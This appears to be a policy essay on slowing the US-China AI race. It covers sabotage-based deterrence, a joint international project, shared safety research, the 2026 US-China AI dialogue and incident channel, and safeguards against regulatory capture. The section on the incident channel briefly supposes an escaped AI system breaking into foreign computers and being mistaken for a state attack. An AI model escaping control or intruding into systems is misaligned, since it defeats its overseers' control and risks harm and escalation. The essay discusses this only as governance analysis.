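American law does not bind Chinese companies, so in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China deter each other. Neither would rush to build superintelligence, because each would expect the other to sabotage the project or destroy its data centres. The three feared that without some such restraint, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse.

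A threat to sabotage a state's AI project will deter the state from sprinting ahead only if its rival is likely to notice the sprint, act and succeed. Suppose that success would be a gain of 100 for the state and a wrecked project a loss of 40. Sprinting then has a positive expected value unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 100/140, or 71 percent. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing, a 70 percent chance of then acting and a 60 percent chance of then succeeding, the combined chance is only 34 percent. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 90 percent to deter the state.

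They could easily be lower. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and that bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race is credible, but a country that carried out a threat to bomb China could face disaster itself.

If deterrence worked, it would prevent either government from gaining a monopoly. But it would not protect people from their own government, and it could give each state a reason to take control of its companies' data centres to protect them.

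Some writers want to concentrate advanced AI research in one joint international project, along the lines of American proposals from 1946 for the international control of atomic energy. Its members would no longer be racing each other. But they would have to give up their own projects and allow enough inspection to prove it, and disagreement over similar terms has long obstructed the control of atomic energy. A joint project would also concentrate AI development more than any other arrangement, so it would be tolerable only if several members could each block a dangerous use. The members would have to agree on this before the project produced powerful AI.

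Sharing safety research requires much less of states. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to give away a good way to keep control of one. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think such research could succeed even if every other form of cooperation failed.

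Making safety research more productive gives no one a monopoly, but it is a poor way to slow the race. In Gan's model, racing developers usually offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain by going faster. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as developers can.

The US and Chinese governments have started more modestly, with talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had held candid and constructive exchanges on AI during trade talks. Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave November as the deadline for the dialogue's next meeting. The two countries also agreed on a channel for AI incidents,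 according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said the United States could not pause, described the agenda on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

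Nothing on this agenda limits the speed of AI development, but the incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an escaped American AI system broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning could keep Beijing from retaliating. The channel would be even more valuable if the two countries were threatening each other with sabotage. IFP also wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare for verifying them.

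### Whom a speed limit protects

According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics including Doctorow and Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. This is a serious objection to a common rule, and the economics supports it more than advocates of pacing usually admit.

Rules cost small companies proportionally more. If inspections and paperwork came to $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Slowing every company equally also keeps the leader in front. Gan defines the best common rule as the one that maximises the developers' joint profits, so it would set the pace a cartel would choose. And since extra competitors make the race more dangerous in most models, a regulator could cite safety as a reason to keep newcomers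 out.

Competition law is meant to stop companies from making such arrangements among themselves. Gan notes that the regular meetings under the Accord may already raise antitrust concerns, and that US authorities judge some joint work on standards case by case. He would treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is useful, but companies that agree to improve their products more slowly also limit what their customers can buy.

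Advocates of a rule can reply that the present race favours incumbents too, because whoever has the most chips goes fastest. How much a rule favours them depends partly on how it limits research compute. If every developer may spend the same *share* of its compute on research, one with ten times as much compute still advances about three times as fast in Gan's model. Allowing every developer the same *amount* would let small ones catch up. This would be fairer and would weaken the leader, but it would also bring more competitors close to the frontier, where each has a reason to cheat. IFP suggests applying a rule only above a high threshold, which would at least spare start-ups that do nothing dangerous.

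The other half of the objection is that whoever enforces the rule could abuse that power. An official who can stop a training run can also stop one that belongs to a political opponent, or let a friendly company continue. Several safeguards could limit this power, but most have drawbacks.

Outside evaluators would keep the regulator from being the only party that knows what the companies are doing. They need to be independent of both the government and the companies. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, so auditors may be lenient to keep their clients.

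Governments could also require companies to disclose what their internal models can do. This would make it harder to build a secret lead, and it would let the public see whether a regulator had treated two similar companies differently. Companies could comply without publishing a model's weights or explaining how they made it. However, when rivals are nearly level, knowing what each other's models can do may tempt them to take more risks.

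Another safeguard is to split authority, so that one body measures capabilities, a second sets the limits and a court hears appeals. No single body could then favour a company without help from the others. IFP already recommends clearer and more specialised roles for the US agencies that deal with AI, though mainly to make them more competent. Divided authority is slow, and if capability doubled every month, it would grow eightfold during a three-month appeal. One solution would be to let a single body order an immediate, short halt that would lapse unless a second body confirmed it.

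Finally, the rule could expire after a fixed period unless the legislature renewed it. Officials would have to justify their power regularly, and a rule that outlived the danger would lapse by default. But developers would keep accumulating chips while the rule slowed their research. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so developers would have 16 times as much after a two-year limit. If they returned to their old research share on the day the rule expired, they would advance four times as fast as they would have at the start, with the same capabilities and only two more years of safety research. The limit would therefore have to loosen in stages, on a schedule that developers knew well in advance.
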